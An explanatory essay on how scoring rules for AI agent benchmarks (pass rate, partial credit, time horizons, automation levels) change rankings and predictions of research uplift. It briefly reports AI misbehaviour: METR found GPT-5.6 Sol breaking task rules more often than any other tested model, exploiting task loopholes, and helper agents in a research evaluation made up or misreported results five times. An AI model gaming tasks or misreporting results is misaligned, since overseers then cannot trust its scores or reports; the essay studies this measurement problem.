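*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, tests agents that operate a desktop computer. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The first OSWorld used pass/fail scores, but the team considered them too coarse for tasks this long. Tasks therefore have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which the grader compares with the computer's final state.

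The table shows the best result for each model at launch in June 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Pass rate | Partial credit | Average credit for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
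| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

Opus 4.8 failed about four in five tasks but earned more than half of the available credit. The pass rate also depends much more on task length than partial credit does. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes, but partial credit stayed high even on the longest tasks.

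A change to the harness can raise the pass rate with almost no effect on partial credit. When Opus 4.7 could take only one action at a time, it passed 13.9% of tasks and earned 49.1% partial credit. When it could take several actions at once, its pass rate rose by almost a third, to 18.2%, but its partial credit was practically the same.

Partial credit also depends on how the evaluator adds it up. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) applied four scoring rules to the same attempts. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has an average of about 25 checks, grouped into about six checkpoints.

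Suppose a slide deck has four checkpoints with 6, 8, 4 and 4 checks, and an agent passes 6, 7, 4 and 2 of them. The table shows how each rule would score this deck, along with the actual average for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

| Rule | Example deck | Comet's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Share of checkpoints with every check passed | 0.50 | 35.4% |
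| Share of checks passed in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | 0.84 | 70.0% |
| Share of all checks passed | 0.86 | 64.7% |

Comet was the best of the seven agents, and its score could be reported as 3% or 70%, depending on the scoring rule. The bottom two rules produce different scores because the last one gives more weight to checkpoints with many checks, and Comet did worse on those.

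The more lenient scores can be misleading about whether a result is usable. One of Comet's slide decks scored 0.54 and 0.59 on the two most lenient rules, but Gill and colleagues called it a visual mess and practically unusable. The deck scored only 0.14 on the rule that requires complete checkpoints, which was closer to their judgement. But they didn't time any repairs, so copying the text into a new deck might still have saved time.

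Under the strictest rule, Comet passed three tasks (2.7%), all of them documents, and the other six agents passed none, so the pass rate can't rank those six. Like a rubric with many mandatory items, this rule is also sensitive to grading errors. If a flawless submission faces 25 checks, and the grader has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one independently, the submission has a 40% chance of being rejected. An expert agreed with the KNOWS graders on 82% of 100 sampled checks, so some of the failures may be the graders' mistakes.

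### When the leader depends on the rule

On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate than GPT-5.5 but slightly less partial credit. The team attributes this to the Claude Opus models being better at turning progress into finished tasks. But the difference in pass rates is only five or six tasks out of 108, and the partial-credit difference is too small to matter.

The scoring rule also affects which model looks cheaper. An attempt cost about $34 with Opus 4.7 and $26 with GPT-5.5. Opus was cheaper per completed task, at $185 compared with $196. When partial credit counts, GPT-5.5 was cheaper, at $52 for credit equal to one full task compared with $69 for Opus.

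A developer can sometimes choose the rule that puts its own model ahead. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a pass rate of 21.2% and partial credit of 53.3% on OSWorld 2.0 for its largest model. That pass rate is higher than the one Opus 4.8 had at launch by less than one task, but the partial credit is lower. Later results may also use different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses 82 tasks from a later release and counts one task that failed to set up properly as 0, which alone could lower a score by up to 1.2 percentage points.

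*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, October 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at simulated banks, with eight attempts per model at each task. In half of the tasks, the models received no further instructions after the first message. On these 25 single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 but a lower pass rate, so the ranking of the two models depended on the scoring rule.

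| Rule | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one pass in eight attempts | 76% | 68% |
| Average score, including partial credit | 0.513 | 0.438 |
| Pass rate | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Tasks with eight passes in eight attempts | 0% | 24% |

Each single-turn attempt scores 0 unless the agent makes the right main decision and completes the required actions. Gemini had 77 passes, 28 partial scores and 95 zeros, while Opus had 84 passes, 4 partial scores and 112 zeros. The averages imply that Gemini's partial scores were about 0.91, so these attempts nearly passed under the rubric.

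Opus ranks first if a partial score is worth nothing, and Gemini ranks first if it is worth almost as much as a pass. If each one is worth v passes, the two models tie when

77 + 28v = 84 + 4v

which gives v ≈ 0.29. Gemini therefore comes out ahead unless a near miss is worth less than about 30% of a pass.

In one task, the agent had to update a loan file and pay two suppliers. Gemini passed once in eight attempts and Opus never did, so their pass rates are almost the same, but Gemini's average score was 0.94 and Opus's was 0.12. Gemini scored 0.93 in each of its seven failures because its only mistake was rewriting a review note without mentioning that supporting documents were already attached, which someone could fix by adding a sentence. Opus made the same omission in all eight attempts, and in five of them it also overpaid the suppliers by a total of $21,320.

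These results don't establish which model is better at banking work. The 95% intervals for the average score are 0.363–0.662 for Gemini and 0.282–0.596 for Opus. For the pass rate, they are 25.5–52.0% for Gemini and 26.5–58.0% for Opus. Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a real difference, but Rupawalla also compared the models directly and found no statistically significant difference in average score or pass rate.

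The intervals are wide because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Opus passed all eight attempts on six tasks and failed all eight on another eight tasks. Its 200 attempts therefore give about as much information as 38 independent ones. Half of Gemini's 28 near misses also came from two tasks, so a different set of tasks might not produce the same reversal. On these attempts, though, the order of the two models does depend on how much credit a near miss gets.

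The choice of grader can also change the ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the attempts, and Opus 5.5 graded them again as a check. Both models were also being tested. Gemini's lead over Opus on average single-turn score was about the same with either grader. On the 25 tasks with further conversation, Opus led by 0.028 with Sol as the grader, and Gemini led by 0.005 with Opus as the grader.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

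Suppose a task has 20 equally weighted steps, and an agent has the same chance p of getting each one right, regardless of how it did on the others. Its average partial credit is p and its pass rate is p²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Average partial credit | Pass rate | Wrong steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The pass rate shows the agent going from usually failing to usually succeeding, although its partial-credit score was already high and rose by nine percentage points. Earlier progress is hard to see in the pass rate, which stays at about 1% or below until reliability exceeds 80%.

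Neither the pass rate nor the partial-credit score is proportional to the work left for a researcher. If a draft has 20 steps and each wrong step takes 15 minutes to repair, average repair time falls from 30 minutes to 15 and then to 3 as step accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 99%. The first improvement saves 15 minutes and the second saves 12, yet the pass rate rises by 24 points in the first case and 46 in the second. Gains in partial credit are proportional to the time saved here, but a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 doesn't make it obvious that repairs have fallen by 90%.

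This arithmetic was central to a debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't. On some tests, models scored no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, and then scores rose sharply. That was worrying because it suggested nobody could predict what the next, larger model could do.

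Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric had produced many of the sudden jumps in score seen as models get larger. Suppose a model's chance p of getting each token (a short piece of text) right improves smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and must match the correct answer exactly, the score is roughly p^L, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply. If the evaluator instead counts wrong tokens, the average count is L × (1 − p), which falls smoothly.

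"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric explains sudden jumps in ability, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. Rescoring the same answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct them largely removed the jumps. Adding test questions showed that small models were already doing better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give a single answer either full credit or none. Choosing a strict enough metric also produced similar jumps in image-processing networks.

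Wei replied in a 2023 post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people often want an exact match. If someone asks for 15 + 23, the answer 37 is no more useful than other wrong answers, and partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by how well they predicted text in training, rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level and then improved, even with continuous metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed that the metric could explain many of the reported jumps, but they had not ruled out real ones.

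Wei's objection is strongest for short answers that nobody can build on. It is weaker for a 20-step analysis with one wrong step, because a researcher may be able to keep the other 19. But the researcher still has to find the wrong step, and a sharp rise in the pass rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the output without checking it.

### Where steps are not independent

Real steps are rarely independent, and this can greatly affect the pass rate. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% partial credit and had a pass rate of 20.6%. If the 27 checkpoints in a task were independent and equally difficult, that partial credit would imply a pass rate of less than one in ten million.

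One reason is that some tasks are much easier than others. If an agent gets every step right on half of its 20-step tasks and gets each step right 80% of the time on the rest, its average partial credit is 0.90, as in the first row of the table above, but its pass rate is about 51% instead of 12%.

Another reason is that one mistake can cause many failures. In Gill and colleagues' analysis of Comet, 124 checks of one type failed, mostly about the structure of the output. 84 of the 124 came from a single original task, in which Comet had produced a deck without the slide structure the user wanted. Counting them as 84 separate mistakes would greatly exaggerate how often Comet goes wrong, and probably also how long the repair would take.

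Agents can correct earlier mistakes, which raises the pass rate, although those tested on OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. Reliability can also fall during a long task. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes agents that collected the right details early but lost them before filling in the final form. A calculation based on short tasks would overestimate such agents' pass rate on long ones.

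Readers can therefore learn little about the pass rate from average partial credit unless the evaluator also reports how the scores are distributed. With 20 equally weighted steps, an average of 0.90 could mean any pass rate from 0 to 90%. The pass rate is 0 if every attempt has exactly two wrong steps, and 90% if nine attempts in ten are perfect and the tenth gets every step wrong. A researcher would have to repair every draft in the first case but only one in ten in the second.

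### How thresholds enter a time horizon

To estimate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's passes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of passing is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

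When a task has a continuous score, whether an attempt passes depends on the threshold the team chose. Suppose three generations of an agent average 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a task, and individual attempts follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.8, their pass rates are about 0%, 16% and 84%. With a threshold of 0.6, they are about 16%, 84% and almost 100%. The average score rises by 0.2 each time, but the third generation looks like the breakthrough with the higher threshold, and the second does with the lower one.

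A pass/fail threshold distorts a time horizon less than the score on a single task, because agents cross the thresholds of different tasks at different times. It still affects the horizon's level. With β = 0.6, an agent has an 80% chance of passing tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. If stricter thresholds halve its odds of passing at every length, its horizon becomes 2.2 times shorter. The growth rate doesn't change if every agent's horizon shrinks by the same factor. It does change if newer agents' horizons shrink by a larger factor than older ones', as METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' verdicts tentatively suggested.

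The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. On OSWorld 2.0 this was broadly true, except among the shortest tasks. Agents earned less than 0.3 partial credit on average on 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up in a moment, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may keep clicking where the pop-up used to be.

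Changes to the task set can also change the estimates. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) kept its method but raised the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed some tasks, generally because they had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that agents could exploit. As a result, the estimated horizons of the 14 models it retested changed somewhat.

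A much larger change came from deciding which attempts to count as passes. In June 2026, METR (2026), in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, reported that the OpenAI model had broken the rules of the tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
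|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several particularly informative long tasks, which makes the middle interval so wide. Counting the attempts as passes puts the estimate far beyond the lengths that the tasks can reliably measure.

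The formula helps explain how the range can be so large. A hypothetical agent that passes 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 10 hours if β = 0.6. If recounting some failures as passes raises that share to 75%, the horizon becomes 57 hours. The recount would probably also flatten the curve, because the agent would no longer do much worse on long tasks than on short ones. If β also falls to 0.3, the horizon rises to about 200 hours, even though the agent's work is the same.

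For GPT-5.6 Sol, 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings from 11.3 hours. At the rate Becker mentioned, one doubling every three to six months, that would be roughly 14 to 27 months of progress.

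## Research results that no test can pass or fail

In open-ended research, nobody can write a test for the right answer because nobody knows it yet. PaperBench and CORE-Bench avoid this problem by using papers whose results are already public. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale 15 months later. That is useful progress, but a system that can reproduce published results may still be poor at discovering new ones.

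A wrong result can also look finished, because a faulty experiment usually produces a number in the same format as a sound one. This happened in the ablation example with the dead switch.

A failed experiment, on the other hand, can be worth having. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that some signal inside a model predicts its mistakes. She asks an agent to test the idea, and the agent finds no effect. If the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a useful signal and a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability that the signal is useful falls to

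(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

She can reasonably drop the idea. But if the agent used so little data that it had only a 30% chance of detecting a useful signal, the probability falls only to 42%, and she has learned very little. A grader that requires a positive result would fail both drafts, and one that requires only a completed experiment would pass both.

### Which parts of a research draft are cheap to check

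A research draft contains code, the runs of that code, an analysis of the results, claims based on the analysis, and a write-up. Each part has some quick checks, but those checks miss different things.

| Part | Quick check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run it from a clean copy | The code runs but compares the wrong things |
| Runs | Compare the logs with the reported settings and results | The data or the baseline was a poor choice |
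| Analysis | Recalculate the figures from the raw results | The measure doesn't capture what the researcher wants to know |
| Claims | Find the result behind each claim | The result has another explanation, or someone has already published it |
| Write-up | Check the length, figures and references | Readers can't follow the argument |

An agent can do most of the checks in the middle column, but those in the last column need someone who knows the field, and sometimes another experiment.

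### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with what they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

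The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was about personas, stable patterns in how a language model behaves. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break personas down into traits, measure them and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). It had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and at least one test on a behaviour it had not trained directly.

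The second question was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops enough to matter, but not when the data change in harmless ways. It also had to show why its method suits this kind of model in particular.

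Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, rented graphics processors for experiments, and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and use AI tools to review its drafts.

The agents did all the research engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing during the TabPFN project, the agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem. In a survey beforehand, nine of 11 of the team's collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

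People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite. None of this help concerned the research itself.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN attempt, gave it 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had also proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs. It beat two existing methods on artificially altered data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes in data, where guessing would score 0.5. Nguyen thought the alarm essentially repeated earlier published work.

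David Africa gave the personas attempt 2 out of 6, a "reject". The agent had picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason. It trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which Africa considered potentially circular. In a fair comparison, the agent's method of changing a model's weights worked no better than an existing method that alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Africa therefore couldn't see what practical or scientific problem the new method solved.

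Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, even after the rewrite. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

Most of the serious faults are the kind in the last column of the table. The agents lacked good judgement about which data to use, what to measure and how much the results proved. Their code ran, and they supplied a script to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Helper agents had made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

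The agents also gave up on their best ideas too soon. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and never went back to them. Those tests were like the weak experiment above, which leaves a 42% chance that the idea was right.

More feedback didn't solve the problem. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that Nguyen and Africa later found. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. We also can't tell how good the reviewer was, because one that rejects everything would have been right about both papers.

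### What the rejected papers were worth

The review form had no question about what the authors would have reused, and nobody estimated how much time the drafts could have saved. Still, both reviewers were impressed with the literature reviews and said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches.

Each paper also contained a minor finding of some interest. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect. Africa called this significant because it was unexpected. In the TabPFN paper, Nguyen confirmed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work.

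That negative result was of little use to Nguyen, who already knew it. A researcher just starting on the question might have saved several days by learning it from the agent, provided she didn't also believe the claim that no other signal could work. The literature review and working experiment code would probably also be more useful to her than to Nguyen. No single partial-credit score can reflect that the same draft may be very useful at the start of a project and almost useless at the end.

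Two papers provide limited evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if their research failed, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative claim about TabPFN. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the reviewers gave specific reasons, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems.

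The team repeated the TabPFN task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, and it didn't do much better. It found and used a real dataset in which the data had changed, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The Opus agents had made the opposite mistake and left more than half of their money unspent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

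### How OpenAI classified its researchers' sessions

Researchers who use agents every day can tell them when they are on the wrong track, but nobody did this while the agents worked in the shadow evaluations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how often such everyday work with agents succeeds inside the company. Its figures are all self-reported, and "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

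OpenAI used an AI agent to grade sessions by whether the agent in each session had done what the researcher asked, and to group them by how long a person would have needed for the task. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's success rates exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome, which could change the result. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 50 succeed, 20 fail and 30 have an uncertain outcome. The reported success rate is 50/70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. OpenAI's chart of success over time also leaves out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, but this just removes noisy points.

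Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work. It is easy to tell whether an agent has repaired a crashed training run, but it may take months to find out whether its suggestion for a new experiment was good, if anyone ever does. The published rates may therefore reflect the easily checked parts of research more than the rest.

### Assisted success

OpenAI's figures include successes in which the agent had help, which tests of agents working alone can't measure. In such a test, an agent that needed one sentence of advice to succeed gets the same score as one that would have failed whatever advice it got.

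The difference can be large. Take a six-hour job for which a researcher needs 30 minutes to review the final draft. Agent C succeeds alone 40% of the time, and its other drafts are worthless. Agent D succeeds alone only 20% of the time, but succeeds in another 60% of cases if she spends ten minutes correcting it along the way. If she does other work while the agents run, her expected times are

- with C: 30 + 0.6 × 360 = 246 minutes
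- with D: 30 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 360 = 108 minutes

C has twice the pass rate, but D saves much more time, assuming she notices the problem at the right moment. If she has to check every half hour to catch it, the ten minutes could easily become an hour.

OpenAI's figure counts sessions with one or more interventions, so a session with a ten-second reply counts the same as one with an afternoon of debugging. Some interventions may also not be responses to mistakes, such as when a researcher changes her mind about what she wants. To estimate the time saved, OpenAI would need to record how long each intervention took and whether the agent could have finished without it.

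Another of its figures suggests that researchers don't watch their agents closely all the time. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But some of the agent work may have been wasted, and a long run time doesn't prove that the result is useful.

### Whether unaided work has improved

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, drew a less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's chart of success and intervention rates. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the length of tasks that agents can do reliably without help had stayed near 15 minutes.

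This can be true even though success rates rose. If s is the share of tasks that succeed and i is the share of those successes with an intervention, the share that succeed without one is

s × (1 − i)

Suppose s rises from 50% to 80% while i rises from 40% to 62.5%. The unaided share stays at 30%, so all the improvement comes from assisted successes.

OpenAI's statement that i was above 50% for tasks of four to eight hours implies that fewer than half of the classified tasks in that group succeeded without an intervention, even if all of them eventually succeeded. This is compatible with METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon, because the two results cover different models and periods, and METR's tasks are more clearly specified.

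Naam's figure of 15 minutes depends heavily on what "reliably" means. On the time-horizon curve from the previous section, with β = 0.6, an agent that succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks has a 50% horizon of about 75 minutes. If it succeeds at 90% of them, its 50% horizon is about three hours. The chart also groups tasks by length, so agents could improve within a group without moving up to the next one.

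The chart could understate progress for two further reasons. First, researchers intervene in some sessions that would have succeeded anyway, so the unaided share is a lower bound on what the agents could have done alone. Second, OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate higher-level tasks than they did in January. If the tasks in each group became harder to specify or check, agents could have improved while the unaided share stayed flat.

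Naam's reading therefore plausibly describes how much work researchers leave entirely to agents, but it is weak evidence that agents have stopped improving, and it doesn't show that they save no more time than before. A researcher who gets a six-hour task done with two short corrections has saved a lot of time, even if the agent can't reliably do the task alone.

### Anthropic's automation levels

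Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, rather than how often it succeeds. It uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks and rated each one from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
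| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps with things like looking up facts or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
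| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, so at least 64% was at "collaborates". Claude did not reach level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

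A level 4 task, where Claude "leads", can include any number of corrections, so many of the tasks in the 26% may be assisted successes. The label also doesn't indicate how long the supervision takes. A task could count as level 4 whether someone approved a finished change in five minutes or steered an agent for most of an afternoon.

The level also doesn't show whether the work is good. The agents in the shadow evaluations seemed to operate at level 4, doing most of the work from a high-level request under light supervision, but the authors rejected both papers.

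These figures are self-reported too. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and the line between levels 3 and 4 is particularly blurred because a person directs the work in both. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for inconsistent ratings to explain entirely, but many tasks may have moved only a short way across that line.

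### Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can sometimes verify a new result, which normally takes an expert. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and cautioned that these were hard to verify without expert review.

The alternative is to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI did this for the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August. The model generated the mathematical arguments. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness.

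In October, OpenAI published a much larger, less completely checked collection of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A family can include several proofs of the same result, so the company was not claiming to have solved 722 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in some of the results without Lean proofs.

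Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after publication. On 7 October, the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which left 719. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, since mathematicians had barely begun to read the rest. The corrections show that a flawed proof, like a failed patch, can be anything from quickly repairable to a complete loss.

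For a mathematician, the two kinds of draft differ mainly in how long they take to review. OpenAI estimates that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no Lean proof. If each took a week to check, one expert would need more than four years to review them all.

A Lean proof removes most of this work, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, because a proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. The proof also doesn't show whether the result is new or important. Even a correct manuscript may need better citations and explanations before other mathematicians can easily use it, and OpenAI has promised to improve both in future releases.

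Outside experts have not endorsed the collection as a whole. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish it, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) says the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group has asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use.

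Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show how many attempts or how much human help the proof took. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would mean the model worked unaided. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

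## What each kind of score predicts about uplift

Most people would expect an agent that passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks to save them more time than one that passes 40%. Since 2025, several studies have estimated how much faster people work with AI, or how much more they produce. Their results allow a rough test of that expectation, although the studies were designed to answer other questions.

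### What the prediction assumes

The simplest prediction is that AI removes a share of the work equal to its pass rate. An agent that passes 50% of the time would cut a two-hour job to an average of one hour, an uplift of 2x. This is correct if the benchmark's tasks resemble the researcher's real work, the grader applies the standard she needs, failed drafts are useless and review takes no time. The table uses invented values to show the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

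| Assumption | What happens instead | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks resemble real work | The agent passes only 30% of the time on real work | 1.4x |
| The grader applies the right standard | Each passing draft needs 40 minutes of repairs | 1.5x |
| Failed drafts are worthless | Each failed draft saves half the work | 4x |
| Review takes no time | Each draft takes 30 minutes to review | 1.3x |
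| All four | All of the above | 1.4x |

Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work, which makes the predicted uplift too high. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, including that their tasks had to be scored automatically. The prediction can also be too low, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and often pick the ones it does well.

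Grading errors can also skew the predicted uplift. The prediction is too high if passing drafts still need repairs, as METR's maintainers usually thought they did, and too low if faulty tests reject usable work. Treating failed drafts as worthless also makes it too low, unless people waste time trying to rescue hopeless ones. Leaving out the time spent reviewing drafts always makes it too high.

These errors partly cancel, so a prediction can be roughly right even if all four assumptions are wrong. But how well they cancel depends heavily on the numbers. If review took an hour instead of 30 minutes, the uplift in the last row would be only 1.05x.

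Partial credit corrects only the assumption about failed drafts. In the example, half the drafts pass and the other half save half the work, so the average credit is 0.75 and the predicted uplift is 4x. The true uplift with all four changes is 1.4x. Partial credit describes the drafts better than the pass rate does, but it gives a worse prediction here because it removes the one error that offset the others.

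Neither score can predict further increases in uplift once agents reach the top of the scale. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk, Joel Becker of METR said that productivity can keep rising after that, for example from 2x to 5x.

### The trial that found a slowdown

METR ran its randomised trial between February and June 2025. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks averaged two hours, and each was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

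The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the developers had forecast that the tasks that allowed AI would be slightly harder, and the 19% adjusts for this. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

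An agent's scores would have been just as misleading. In METR's August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at issues from two projects, one of which (stdlib-js) was also in the trial. The simplest prediction from that pass rate is a 38% cut in time. METR's estimated repair times for the same agent's drafts imply a 46% cut before review.

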